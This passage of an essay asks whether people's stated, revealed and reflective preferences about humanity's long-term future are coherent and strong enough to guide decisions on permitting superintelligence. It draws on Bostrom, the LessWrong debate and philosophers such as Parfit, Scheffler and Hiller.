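# Whether people's preferences about the long-term future are coherent enough to guide choices about AI risk

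## The question and the terms it needs

Governments may have to decide whether to allow superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It could kill everyone alive, and some writers think it almost certainly would. It could also speed up medicine so much that people now living would no longer die of old age, as other writers expect. A government can permit the technology, forbid it, or wait in the hope that it becomes safer. Suppose that it wants to do whatever its citizens prefer.

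That is natural to want, since the citizens would run the risk and benefit from the cure. The government could instead apply a moral theory, but moral theories disagree sharply about this choice. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) judges it from a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Such a view can favour a large gamble, because everyone now alive will die within decades if no cure arrives. Bostrom contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which also counts all the generations that might come to exist and so makes extinction a central concern.

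One possible way around that disagreement is to follow people's preferences. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom comes close to requiring this, since he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. But preferences can guide a government only if people have them and they are more than a reaction to how the question was put.

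### Stated, revealed and reflective preference

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked, as in a poll or an experiment. A revealed preference is what a person's choices show they prefer, given the options they had. A reflective preference is what a person would prefer after thinking carefully, with relevant information, about the options and whether their own answers are consistent.

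An invented example shows how much these can differ. A pollster asks Ruth, who is 62, whether the government should permit a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing ageing. She immediately says no, so her stated preference is for a ban.

Her choices suggest something else. She spends what she can spare on her health and her grandchildren, she votes for whichever party promises the most for hospitals, and she once joined the trial of a heart drug that had a real chance of killing her. She has never given money or time to any cause concerned with human survival. An economist who looked only at these choices might conclude that she cares far more about a longer life for herself and her family than about what happens to humanity in later centuries, and that she would take the gamble.

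Now suppose Ruth spends two weeks studying the best evidence on both sides. She learns where the 10% comes from and how fast safety research might lower it. She also notices that she accepted a risk to her own life in the drug trial but refuses a similar risk to everybody. She decides she can defend the difference because other people never agreed to the risk, and she ends up in favour of waiting ten years. A government could therefore ban, permit or delay the technology and in each case claim to be doing what Ruth prefers.

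None of the three is a safe guide by itself. People can state a preference without having to act on it, and they may have had no view until a pollster asked. Haggstrom imagines asking the average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to swear in disbelief rather than name a percentage. He takes this as a sign that most people's preferences differ from the narrow concern with their own well-being that Bostrom's analysis assumes, and he may be right. But someone who has never weighed such things and has no preference to report could react the same way.

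Choices usually require giving something up, which makes them harder to fake, but they depend on which options are available. Ruth can't buy a noticeably smaller chance of human extinction, so the fact that she never has is weak evidence about how much she wants one.

Reflective preferences avoid both problems, at least in principle. But nobody can observe them directly, which gives considerable power to anyone who claims to know what they are. Haggstrom considers a defender of rapid development who replies that people are confused about their true preferences, which really favour an early launch. He calls this a kind of paternalism and rejects it when pursuing longer lives means a 95% chance that everyone dies. His own side could make the same reply, though. Someone who finds that the public cares little about the distant future can always answer that it would care on reflection.

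### Coherent, firm and strong

A set of preferences is coherent if it is free of cycles, unaffected by irrelevant wording, and consistent across times and probabilities. Ruth could fall short in any of these ways:

- She has a cycle if she prefers a ban to a delay, a delay to permission, and permission to a ban.
- Irrelevant wording affects her if she accepts a plan with "a 90% chance that everyone survives" and rejects the same plan with "a 10% chance that everyone dies".
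- She is inconsistent over time if she now wants the government to save two lives in 2051 rather than one in 2050, but in 2050, having learned nothing new, wants it to save the one.
- She is inconsistent across probabilities if she would rather save a million people for certain than have an 80% chance of saving a million and a half, yet would rather have a 20% chance of saving the million and a half than a 25% chance of saving the million.

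In the example about probabilities, going from the 100% and 80% chances to the 25% and 20% chances divides both by four and leaves the outcomes the same. If Ruth weighs each outcome by its chance, this doesn't change which option is worth more to her. If she prefers a certain million to an 80% chance of a million and a half, she should also prefer a 25% chance of the million to a 20% chance of the million and a half. No fixed values for the two outcomes will produce both of her answers. In the example about 2050, Ruth can consistently care less about harms the later they come. She is inconsistent in changing her mind merely because the date has drawn near.

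These inconsistencies matter to a government that uses Ruth's preferences to choose policy. If her preferences form a cycle, she will prefer some alternative to whatever the government chooses. If the wording of a question changes her answer, whoever drafts the question decides the policy. If her preferences reverse over time, she will vote in 2050 against the plan she supports today. And if her preferences shift with the probabilities, her answer can depend on when officials ask. For example, if there is a 25% chance that the choice between the million and the million and a half will arise, she picks the gamble when asked beforehand but the certain million when asked after the choice has arisen.

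Preferences are incomplete when some pairs of options are unranked, which is different from being ranked as equally good. Ruth may have no view on whether ten more years of life for everyone now living would outweigh a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction in the year 3000. She can lack that view without contradicting herself.

Coherence describes how a person's preferences fit together, while firmness and strength can belong to a single preference. A preference is firm if the person still favors the same option when someone rewords the question, argues about it or asks it again. It is strong if the person would give up a lot to satisfy it.

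Someone may say that humanity ought to go on after their death, however the question is worded and whatever arguments they hear, and still refuse to pay ten pounds a year towards it. Their preference is firm but weak. Someone else may be ready to give up half their income to prevent extinction after reading a story about the last children on Earth, but only a tenth after seeing the same facts in a table. This preference is strong, because a tenth of one's income is still a lot, and even firm, because its direction never changes. But it is not coherent, because the amount depends on how the facts are presented. Circular preferences can also be firm, as Ruth's would be if she gave the same three circular answers every year for the rest of her life.

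Evidence for one of these properties is easily mistaken for evidence of another. If nine in ten people tell a pollster that human extinction would be bad, the poll shows agreement on the direction of their preference. It doesn't show what any of them would give up to prevent extinction, or whether they would say the same about extinction a thousand years from now.

### The exchange under Bostrom's paper

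Bostrom's paper appeared in February 2026 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Its models count the length and quality of the lives of people now living. In the simplest model, an early launch lengthens those lives on average unless the risk of annihilation is about 97% or more. Bostrom added in the discussion that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, all things considered. He thought its implications were worth working out because it might form part of a more plausible view.

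Several readers objected that the models leave out what people want. Jan Kulveit, in a comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said the paper did deal with concern for one's children, but that he had left analysis of the wish for the world not to end for possible future work. Another LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, says one of the paper's biggest weaknesses is that it discounts how much people care about the survival of the species, apart from their own lives and those of their families. The post also says that calculations like Bostrom's may guide part of the public debate once medical results from AI look promising enough for people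 to argue about rushing ahead.

The sharpest disagreement was over how strong this concern for the species is. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued in the thread under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that most people have some concern for the future of humanity and that it is "really quite strong". He did not think this concern was particularly coherent, but he thought the same of practically all ethical behaviour in large populations. He also granted that people care less about future people than about people today.

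Matthew Barnett, who wants faster AI development for its medical benefits, asked how anyone would test Habryka's claim. "Almost every way I can think of measuring this seems to falsify it," he wrote. He appealed first to revealed preference, meaning behaviour such as how people save and how many children they have, and then to stated preference, as measured by surveys. The third kind, reflective preference, is what people would value on reflection. Barnett called any strong concern found there speculative, and asked how anyone could know. He found no clear support for the claim in any of the three.

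Each man also rejects one of the moral theories. Habryka compared Bostrom's welfare calculation to the reasoning of a sociopath who does not want to die and is indifferent to killing others. Barnett objects that an impersonal view treats billions of living people as a rounding error, since more than 10^23 possible future people will outweigh anything on the other side. That leaves them to argue about what people actually want. Barnett believes that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. If he is right, a government that followed people's preferences would mostly act like one that maximised the welfare of the living, and Kulveit's objection would lose much of its force.

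Habryka and Barnett are partly addressing different questions, however. Habryka mainly accused the paper of assuming that people would not mind extinction at all so long as everyone alive gets to live out their days happily, which he distinguished from caring less about future people. Barnett does not defend such indifference, and he acknowledges that most people have some concern for humanity's future. He asks whether that concern could override a person's interest in whether they will develop Alzheimer's disease or whether their parents will die. Many people could care about humanity's future, but not enough to override those personal interests.

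A made-up example shows how the strength of someone's concern for humanity's future affects the risk they would accept. Suppose Ruth values a cure for ageing at 10 points and counts the deaths of herself and everyone she knows as a loss of 90. If nothing else mattered to her, she would accept a risk of up to 10%, the point at which a 90% chance of gaining 10 balances a 10% chance of losing 90. If she also counts the end of humanity as a further loss of 10 points, the highest risk she will accept falls only to about 9%. If she counts it as a further loss of 100, it falls to 5%. She cares about extinction in both cases, but only the stronger concern makes much difference to what she would want the government to do.

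Suppose Habryka is also right about coherence, and Ruth rates humanity's end as a loss of anywhere from 10 to 100 points depending on how the question is worded. A government that puts the risk at 30% can still refuse on her behalf, and one that puts it at 1% can still go ahead. Her incoherence prevents an answer only when the government's estimate is between 5% and about 9%. Polls, experiments and behaviour can help to settle whether real people resemble Ruth. Do people have preferences about humanity's long-term future that are strong and firm enough to change a decision about AI, and how much coherence does such a decision need?

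## The argument from harm to oneself and one's descendants

A person can oppose human extinction without having any feelings about humanity. It may be enough that she does not want anyone to kill her, her children, or the people her children will love. The argument goes like this:

1. I firmly prefer not to be killed.
2. I firmly prefer that my children not be killed, at whatever date.
3. My children will feel the same about their own children, and I care about what my children care about. So I prefer that my grandchildren not be killed.
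4. The same step leads from my grandchildren to my great-grandchildren, and so on without end.
5. Extinction by killing, in which humanity ends through the deaths of everyone alive at the time, would strike some generation of my descendants.
6. So I prefer that it never happen.

If this argument works, it identifies a preference about the distant future that ordinary people would reach on reflection. Barnett could not find such a preference. The argument starts from attachments people clearly have, and it needs no moral theory because every premise is about what someone wants.

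This argument is a reconstruction, and the closest published argument concerns duties. In *Intergenerational justice and the chain of obligation*, Howarth (1992) argues that people have obligations to the actual children of today, who will have obligations to their own children, and so on. The philosopher John Passmore had the similar idea of a "chain of love". Grey (2004) calls Passmore's *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974) seminal.

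Obligations pass from one generation to the next more easily than preferences do, because preferences extend only as far as people actually care. Suppose Ruth, the invented 62-year-old, must leave her daughter able to meet her own obligations, and the daughter is obliged to provide for a son. Then Ruth must leave enough for both of them, however she feels about it.

### Where the chain starts

Almost everyone has a firm and strong preference not to be killed. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them at once on tails. But Ruth's wish to stay alive gives her no reason to mind an extinction in 2300, when she expects to be long dead. Beyond her own lifetime, the argument has to rely on her concern for her children.

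Descendants do extend the argument some way into the future. One of Ruth's grandchildren is four and may well be alive in 2100. If Ruth learned that someone planned to kill him that year, she would be appalled, and knowing that she would be dead by then would hardly comfort her.

People without children can't accept the second premise as it stands. Many of them have a niece, a godson or a pupil whose death would hurt them as much as a child's would hurt a parent, and they can start the argument from that person if love, rather than genes, links one generation to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, think the link is usually love. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that people like having children and families, and that most don't care about spreading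 their genes.

If they are right, an adopted daughter can begin the chain as well as a biological one. But then descent alone gives Ruth no motive to care about a great-great-grandchild she will never meet. And the argument does not apply to someone who loves nobody younger than herself. She could still mind a later extinction, but only for some other reason, such as an attachment to humanity as such.

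### Caring about what one's children care about

Ruth's daughter cares about her own children and about a football club. Ruth wants the club to win only because her daughter is happier when it does. If Ruth cared about later generations in the same way, only for their effect on her daughter's happiness, her concern would not extend to events after her daughter's death. A massacre in 2300, for example, could not make her daughter miserable, because her daughter would already be dead.

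So Ruth has to care whether her daughter's wishes come true even after both of them are dead. This is plausible, since people often carry out the wishes of the dead. A widow may look after a garden for years because her husband loved it. But the widow knew her husband, while further down the chain Ruth would have to care about the wishes of people who do not exist yet, concerning other people who do not exist yet.

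The early links hold without the premise about caring for what others care about, because Ruth knows her grandchildren and loves them directly. The argument needs that premise for later generations, whom she will never meet, and there we have the least reason to believe it. Ruth cares about her daughter's deepest wishes, but this does not prove that she cares about those of her daughter's great-granddaughter.

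### How concern fades

Even if some concern survives every step, it may still shrink. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) ran eight studies with 6,866 participants and found that roughly 20% showed concern for all possible future generations. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) write that most people agree a future extinction would be bad but tend to discount the needs, rights and welfare of future generations.

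A person's total concern for a distant generation of descendants depends on how fast concern shrinks with each generation and on how many descendants there are. For example, Ruth might give her own death a weight of 1, each child's death a half, each grandchild's a quarter, and so on, halving with each generation. (These numbers are invented, and many parents would put their children well above a half.) If everyone has two children, Ruth has two children at a half each, four grandchildren at a quarter and eight great-grandchildren at an eighth, so the weights in every generation add up to 1, however remote it is.

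If people have 1.5 children on average, the total falls by a quarter with each generation. The series 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 and so on adds up to 3, so all the descendants Ruth will ever have matter three times as much to her as she does herself. In general, if each step multiplies concern by *c* and each person has *n* children, the total for generation *k* is (*c* × *n*)^*k*. With *c* at a half:

| Children per person | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren | Tenth generation | All generations together |
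|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 9.3 | no limit |

Ruth's attitude to each individual is the same in all three rows. Yet the tenth generation counts for 6% as much as her own life, just as much, or nine times as much, depending on a difference of half a child per person. It would be surprising if anyone's real preferences followed such a rule, but any rule under which concern shrinks by a fixed proportion each generation has this feature.

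An event that kills everyone happens once, to the people then alive, so its weight is the sum for those generations rather than the total of 3. If it comes when Ruth's ninth, tenth and eleventh generations are living, and people have 1.5 children, those generations weigh 0.075, 0.056 and 0.042, and she would mind the event about a sixth as much as her own death. With two children per person, the same event would weigh 3, as much as one that killed Ruth, her children and her grandchildren tomorrow.

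Halving Ruth's concern with each generation weakens it but, in principle, never eliminates or reverses it. By the tenth generation, though, a descendant has about a thousandth of the weight that Ruth gives herself, and she may be unable to tell so small a concern from none. If a pollster asks her about it twice, her answer may depend on her mood or on the wording. Her preference about distant descendants can therefore be unstable even if each generation's concern for the next is firm.

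People may owe even distant generations a minimum level of concern. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener discusses the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that the present generation as a whole may be justified in caring less about later generations because it is less closely related to them. Riedener replies, as Mogensen himself had emphasised, that nobody is less closely related to their own descendants than to a complete stranger. Since people ought to care considerably about strangers, kinship can't justify caring less than that about people in the far future.

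He is writing about what people ought to care about, but the point can be put in terms of what Ruth does care about. If she gives a stranger's death a thousandth of the weight of her own, her concern for each descendant falls to that level at about the tenth generation and stays there. From then on, she cares about her descendants only as much as she cares about strangers, so the argument no longer depends on their being related to her.

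Riedener also looks for reasons to care even less about far future people than about strangers today. One is authenticity. He thinks it is inauthentic to act for the sake of something whose value one doesn't genuinely appreciate, and he expects lives ten or a hundred thousand years from now to differ radically from ours. He seems to me to move too quickly from this to caring less when it comes to killing.

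 Ruth does not need to know what her remote descendants will enjoy in order to understand that they would rather not be killed.

### Family lines merge

With two children per person, Ruth would have about 8.6 billion descendants in the 33rd generation, roughly a thousand years from now if a generation takes 30 years. That is more people than are alive today. Long before then, her descendants will have children with one another, so the same person will descend from her by many routes. If her line lasts that long, it will probably include nearly everyone.

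This supports the premise that extinction by killing would kill Ruth's descendants. The premise can still be false, because some family lines die out and Ruth can't know whether hers will. But if she has any descendants in the year 3000, she will probably have a great many, and an event that kills everyone then will kill them too.

Merging also blurs the difference between family and strangers. Riedener notes that it isn't clear whether any individual is less closely related to a random person ten thousand years from now than to a random person today. Ruth's total concern for a generation also comes to depend on how she counts. If she adds up her concern along every route of descent, each generation still totals 1, now spread over billions of people. If she counts each person once, by the shortest route, the total must fall once the number of people stops doubling. With a world population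 of eight billion, her total concern for the 43rd generation would be less than a thousandth of her concern for herself.

### Generations overlap

Ruth might try to stop the chain by caring about people who are alive today and ignoring everyone who comes later. The economist John Quiggin argues in *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) that there is no such stopping point, because different generations are alive at the same time and many of today's children will still be alive in 2100. Matt McIrvin, a reader of the post, commented that his grandmother was alive and well, and that his daughter would reach the same age in 2099.

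Quiggin argues against pure time preference, which means giving a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, each year of a daughter's life counts about half as much as her mother's year at the same age, because it comes 25 years later. Her own child's life counts about a quarter as much as the grandmother's. Yet all three may be alive at the same time, and nobody who thinks that living people matter equally can accept those weights.

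Riedener gives a different example against pure time preference. Suppose the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for a birthday "tomorrow". So if concern for descendants fades, something other than the passing of time probably explains it, such as the lack of any relationship with them.

Quiggin drew a stronger conclusion in an earlier post, *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations* (2007). He argued that if people at every date treat everyone then alive as equals, they must treat all present and future people as equals. The first commenter doubted that this follows, since someone may be committed to equality with A, and A to equality with B, without the first person being committed to equality with B. The inference is even more doubtful when the link is love. For example,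 Ruth might love her son-in-law, who loves an old schoolfriend she dislikes.

Quiggin's argument does rule out a sharp cut-off in concern for future people. If Ruth cared about everyone born before 2050 and no one born after, she would care about some people but not their younger siblings. A gradual decline creates no such division, so the overlap between generations is no argument against it. Quiggin's premise that everyone alive counts equally is also a moral claim, and it poorly describes what most people want. Ruth cares far more about her grandson than about a stranger his age, and she isn't confused.

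Overlap doesn't guarantee that anyone will act, either. Another commenter on the 2007 post, aaron_m, imagined people who care only about those now alive. Cutting emissions would burden them immediately and bring most of its benefits after their deaths, so they do nothing. Their children face the same choice and also do nothing. In this way, a danger that takes a century of work to remove could kill everyone, even if every generation loved its children.

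### Descendants who might never exist

Anca Gheaus, in *The Chain of Love and Duty*, imagines having walked from Romania to Germany to meet her son's father instead of flying. They would have met many weeks later, and any child they had would have been someone else. A decision about superintelligence would shift the timing of meetings and conceptions all over the world. Within a few generations, the people alive if it were banned would be entirely different from those alive if it were permitted.

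Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit gave its best-known statement. If a policy leaves a poorer world to people who would not have existed without it, it is hard to name anyone the policy made worse off. Howarth answers by starting from duties to children who already exist, whose identity no longer depends on what anyone decides. Gheaus also starts from existing children. She thinks they have a claim to adequate life prospects, including the chance to bring up a new generation in decent conditions.

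The problem undermines preferences about descendants less than duties to them. Ruth can want nobody to kill her great-grandchildren, whoever they turn out to be, just as expectant parents want a healthy baby before they know who it is. Suppose a policy adopted now leads to a woman being born in 2150 and killed at 30. She may owe her existence to the policy, but the killing is plainly bad for her, and that is what Ruth objects to.

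Still, concern for descendants may fade partly because distant ones are not yet particular people. Ruth's preference about her grandson comes from knowing him, whereas her great-great-granddaughter could be any of countless possible people.

### Extinction that kills no one

Humanity could also end because everyone lives out a full life but nobody has children. The argument gives no reason to object to this, because it rests entirely on the wish that certain people not be killed. Gheaus's version applies to some of these cases, since people who want children and can't have them lose something important. But nobody would suffer that loss if everyone freely chose not to have children.

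The table's row for 1.5 children per person is a case of this kind. If all of humanity kept to that average, eight billion people would dwindle to almost none in about 80 generations. Ruth's total is a finite 3 in a world where humanity dies out anyway, and nothing in the premises would lead her to object.

The argument has a similar gap in the case that matters most for AI. If a superintelligence kills everyone in 2035, it will kill Ruth, her children and her grandchildren, but not her great-great-grandchildren, who will never exist. The first few links in the chain already cover everyone who would die, so the later links add nothing. The argument covers unborn descendants only if the danger comes late enough for them to face it, for example because a government has postponed the launch for a century without making it safe. If the launch is early, the argument therefore counts much the same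 people as Bostrom does when he adds up the lives of those now living.

### The argument from ailing parents

Love for one's family can also be a reason to want superintelligence sooner. Suppose Ruth's mother is 88 and has Alzheimer's disease, and Ruth firmly prefers that her mother not die of it. Her mother feels the same about her own sister, who has cancer, and Ruth cares about what her mother cares about. If superintelligence would cure them both, Ruth prefers that it arrive before they die.

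This chain is short, since nobody can help the ancestors who are already dead. But all the people in it exist, Ruth knows them, and their deaths are close. Bostrom, who estimates that 170,000 people die each day, makes the same comparison. People love their parents and grandparents as well as their children and grandchildren, and he thinks the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

Whether they cancel depends on the weights, as another example with invented numbers shows. Ruth again gives herself a weight of 1, each of her two children a half and each of her four grandchildren a quarter, for a total of 3. She gives her mother a half. Launching superintelligence now has a 10% risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 5%. A successful launch would cure everyone. If the launch is delayed, her mother will certainly die before it, and for simplicity everyone else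 will survive until then.

If the launch goes ahead now, Ruth's expected loss is 10% of 3.5, or 0.35. If the government waits, she loses her mother, which is 0.5, and then faces a 5% risk to the remaining 3, which adds 0.15. That totals 0.65, nearly twice as much, so she should favour launching now. If her mother had already died, her expected loss would be 0.30 from launching and 0.15 from waiting, so she should favour waiting. Launching is the better choice for her only if she gives her mother a weight above about a sixth.

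Ruth may object that these sums treat all deaths alike. She may think it far worse for a machine to kill a child of four than for a woman of 88 to die of an illness, and many people would agree with her. If she gives the killings twice the weight, the expected loss is 0.70 for launching now and 0.80 for waiting. If she gives them three times the weight, the losses are 1.05 and 0.95, and she should prefer to wait. The premises include her preference that nobody kill her family, but they don't specify whether she considers such a killing two or three times as bad as losing her mother to disease.

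At most, then, the argument shows what a parent should prefer, but not how strongly. Someone who accepts every step should want no generation of her descendants to be killed, if preventing it doesn't require giving up anything else she cares about. But Ruth may lose her mother as a result of a decision about superintelligence, so she also needs to know how much weight to give her descendants' survival relative to that loss.

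## Wanting humanity to continue when no one is harmed

Ruth's love for her family gives her no reason to mind extinction by childlessness, in which people stop having children and the last of them die of old age. Many people would still mind it, so they must want something for humanity beyond the survival of particular people. That wish could count against a gamble on superintelligence even if the gamble offered everyone now alive a long and happy life.

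### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war with survivors, and pollsters have since found much the same. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater. He argued that the earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the survivors could have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

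With a population of eight billion, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills 80 million more. If only deaths matter, going from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as going from the first war to the second. Parfit's answer makes sense only if extinction is bad for some reason besides the deaths. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, even if humanity never goes extinct. In that case others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

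Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, compares two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion. In each, a catastrophe kills 10 billion. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad, because extinction is bad only to the extent that the dying is. On a further-loss view, the catastrophe that leaves nobody is worse, because it also prevents whatever good later people would have enjoyed or achieved. The views differ most when everyone freely decides not to have children. An equivalence theorist finds nothing to regret in this, whereas the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view.

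Someone who disagrees with Parfit about which drop is bigger may still see the loss of all later generations as a further loss, but regret 7.92 billion deaths more. To find out whether people see any further loss, we have to ask them about a case in which humanity ends without anyone being killed.

### Scheffler's two scenarios

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. (By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own.) He predicts that most people would feel "profound dismay". Few would be indifferent because they won't be there to see it, and few would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and oppression to decide whether the collision was good news. If he is right, people care about some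 things that they will never experience.

Scheffler grants that people would be horrified just because the asteroid would kill everyone they love who was still alive. But he also expects them to lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in her work, because a cure may take longer than the time left, and even one found tomorrow would not help people for long. He thinks people would lose interest in much of science, political reform and environmental protection for the same kind of reason.

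Scheffler then considers a case in which no one is killed, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where the whole human race has become infertile. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) include his quotation from James, who describes a world of "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise". Its people lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature, which give immediate pleasure and would not seem to depend on humanity having a future.

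Scheffler infers from such reactions that much of what we value depends on our confidence that others will live after us. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists medical research, activism and having children among the things he thinks would lose their value for us if no one lived after us, and, more tentatively, philosophy, music and the pleasures of food, drink and sex.

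Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will die before long and world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it, whereas universal infertility would strike us as a catastrophe. He draws the stronger conclusion that it matters more to us that strangers come into existence than that we and the people we love survive. If this were true of Ruth, she would turn down a cure for her own and her daughter's ageing if it put the birth of those strangers at serious risk.

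Scheffler's claim may not be true of many people. By "we" he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes, and he leaves out those who believe in a life after death. He also admits that guesses about how one would feel in the situation he imagines are unreliable and impossible to check.

### Two losses at once

Avram Hiller (2023) objects in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that the people in the novel face two losses at once. They will die, as we all will, and nobody will come after them. We can't tell from their despair which loss they mind more.

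Hiller illustrates the problem with invented values. Suppose we assign 11,000 to a world in which we live indefinitely and new generations keep arriving, 10,000 to the world as it is, in which we die and others follow, and 100 to the infertile world, in which we die and nobody follows. Losing our own long lives lowers the value by 1,000, and losing our successors as well lowers it by another 9,900, so successors seem to matter nearly ten times as much.

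In another possible world, we live on indefinitely and no one new arrives. That world is worth 1,100 if the two goods add together, but the other figures don't require them to add. Someone could consistently value it at 10,500 and prefer it to the world as it is.

Hiller compares the two goods to the apples and oranges that a traveller takes into the desert instead of water. Losing either fruit is no disaster while she has the other, but losing both will kill her. It would be a mistake to conclude that whichever fruit she lost last was the more valuable.

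Hiller considers the objection that nobody can live indefinitely, so a world of long lives and no successors has no bearing on what anyone should do. Hiller replies that our deepest values might still favour ourselves. The prospect of superintelligence further weakens the objection. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, a government might have to weigh longer lives for people already alive against the existence of later generations. Some people may want successors mainly because they expect to die, and that wish could fade if they no longer expected to.

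Hiller imagines a people who have long known that they will die without successors, and a kind god who offers them a choice between long lives and new generations. He suspects that many, if not most, would choose the long lives, but he wants social scientists to study the question.

His objection is compatible with the more modest claim that people who expect to die would also mind having no successors. Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*, finds it understandable that doomsday would demoralise someone, however they feel about their own death, because it is a separate catastrophe. Susan Wolf, in her response to Scheffler, argues that members of a last generation could still find value in their lives. Both may be right, since people can regret something deeply and still live well.

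The novel is also an awkward test because its infertile world is not harmless. James's characters know that no younger people will look after them in old age, so they hoard goods. Hiller notes that plain selfishness therefore explains part of the collapse. He adds that anyone who has spent a lifetime working towards a goal, whatever it is, will despair on learning it is out of reach. Scheffler doubts that such a shock could account for all the badness, and he is probably right. But a last generation that had known its situation since childhood, and had machines to nurse it, might be much more cheerful than James's.

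### A pill that leaves everyone better off

In the thread under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Habryka tried to remove these complications by imagining that everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. He was very confident that practically any elected politician, if asked how bad this would be, would call it extremely catastrophic, provided they could be persuaded to take the question seriously.

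Habryka is probably right about what politicians would say. Bostrom's models imply that nothing is wrong with a world where everyone is infertile but happy, and this does conflict with ordinary opinion. But a politician who hears "everyone becomes infertile" may think of pensions, empty schools and voters who badly want children, and may keep thinking of them after Habryka says that everyone is happy. Politicians also risk nothing by calling extinction a catastrophe.

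The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that would make everyone now alive as well off as they could be, but also infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, puts each living person's well-being at 8 without the pill and 10 with it. Without the pill, a great many people would live later, each with a well-being of 10.

Jeff McMahan, whose explanation Roberts examines, thinks that taking the pill would make things worse, and he counts extinction as the worst practically possible outcome. Everyone alive would gain from the pill, so his reason has to concern the people who could have had good lives but would now never exist. He holds that these possible people matter for their own sakes, and that a happy life is a benefit to the person who lives it. Nearly everyone agrees that the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to have that child, and he argues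 that the happiness a child would enjoy should likewise be a reason to have one.

Roberts agrees that possible people matter but thinks that creating a miserable child and not creating a happy one are not equivalent. She holds that a loss counts against a world only if the person who suffers it exists there at some time. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the world she lives in, but a happy child's loss doesn't count against a world where she is never conceived. Roberts didn't have a third child, and she thinks that having one would have made the world neither better nor worse, other things being equal, even though the child would have been happy. She takes the same neutral view of extinction.

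Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, on which an act is wrong only if individuals could reasonably object to a principle that permits it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, explain that the theory considers only the reasons individuals have for objecting. People who will never exist have no such reasons. Finneron-Burns therefore holds that extinction can be wrong only because of its effects on people who do exist, such as pain, early death and the distress of knowing that humanity is ending.

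Distress of that kind would explain why it is wrong to force infertility on people who mind it, but not why they mind. As Scheffler says of the asteroid, we would have nothing to be distressed about if the later event did not matter to us. Finneron-Burns can leave open why people care about extinction, because she is asking what makes it wrong. For a government that follows preferences, the fact that people care is already relevant. If everyone gladly took Glover's pill, such a government would have no objection either.

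### Whether humanity has value of its own

Someone may regret the end of humanity as people regret the loss of a language, without thinking of anyone who is harmed by it. Frick (2017) defends a view of this sort in *On the survival of humanity*. He thinks that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature do, and that the appropriate response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. He does not want humanity merely to survive, and he concedes that the reason to preserve it could be defeated if people's lives were very bad.

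Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that this view and others like it run into trouble over how much the extra value counts. His argument goes in steps:

1. Imagine an endless future in which every life is barely not worth living. Extinction, with everyone now alive living out a full life, would be better than that. He expects Frick to agree.
2. Imagine instead that every life is barely worth living. Almost everyone would prefer this future to extinction.
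3. Move from one future to the other by improving a single life at a time.
4. Just before the good lives outweigh the bad, the total welfare is slightly negative. If humanity's survival has value of its own, it can tip the balance in favour of this future, although the lives in it are bad on the whole.

For example, suppose that a million people will live, each life worth either plus one or minus one, and that humanity's survival is worth 50 on the same scale. With 499,990 good lives and 500,010 bad ones, total welfare is minus 20, but a view like Frick's puts the overall value at plus 30. Frick could avoid this result by saying that survival has value only when total welfare is positive, but Fanciullo thinks that restriction would be arbitrary. Fanciullo prefers the simpler view that the welfare of future lives is the only reason to prevent extinction.

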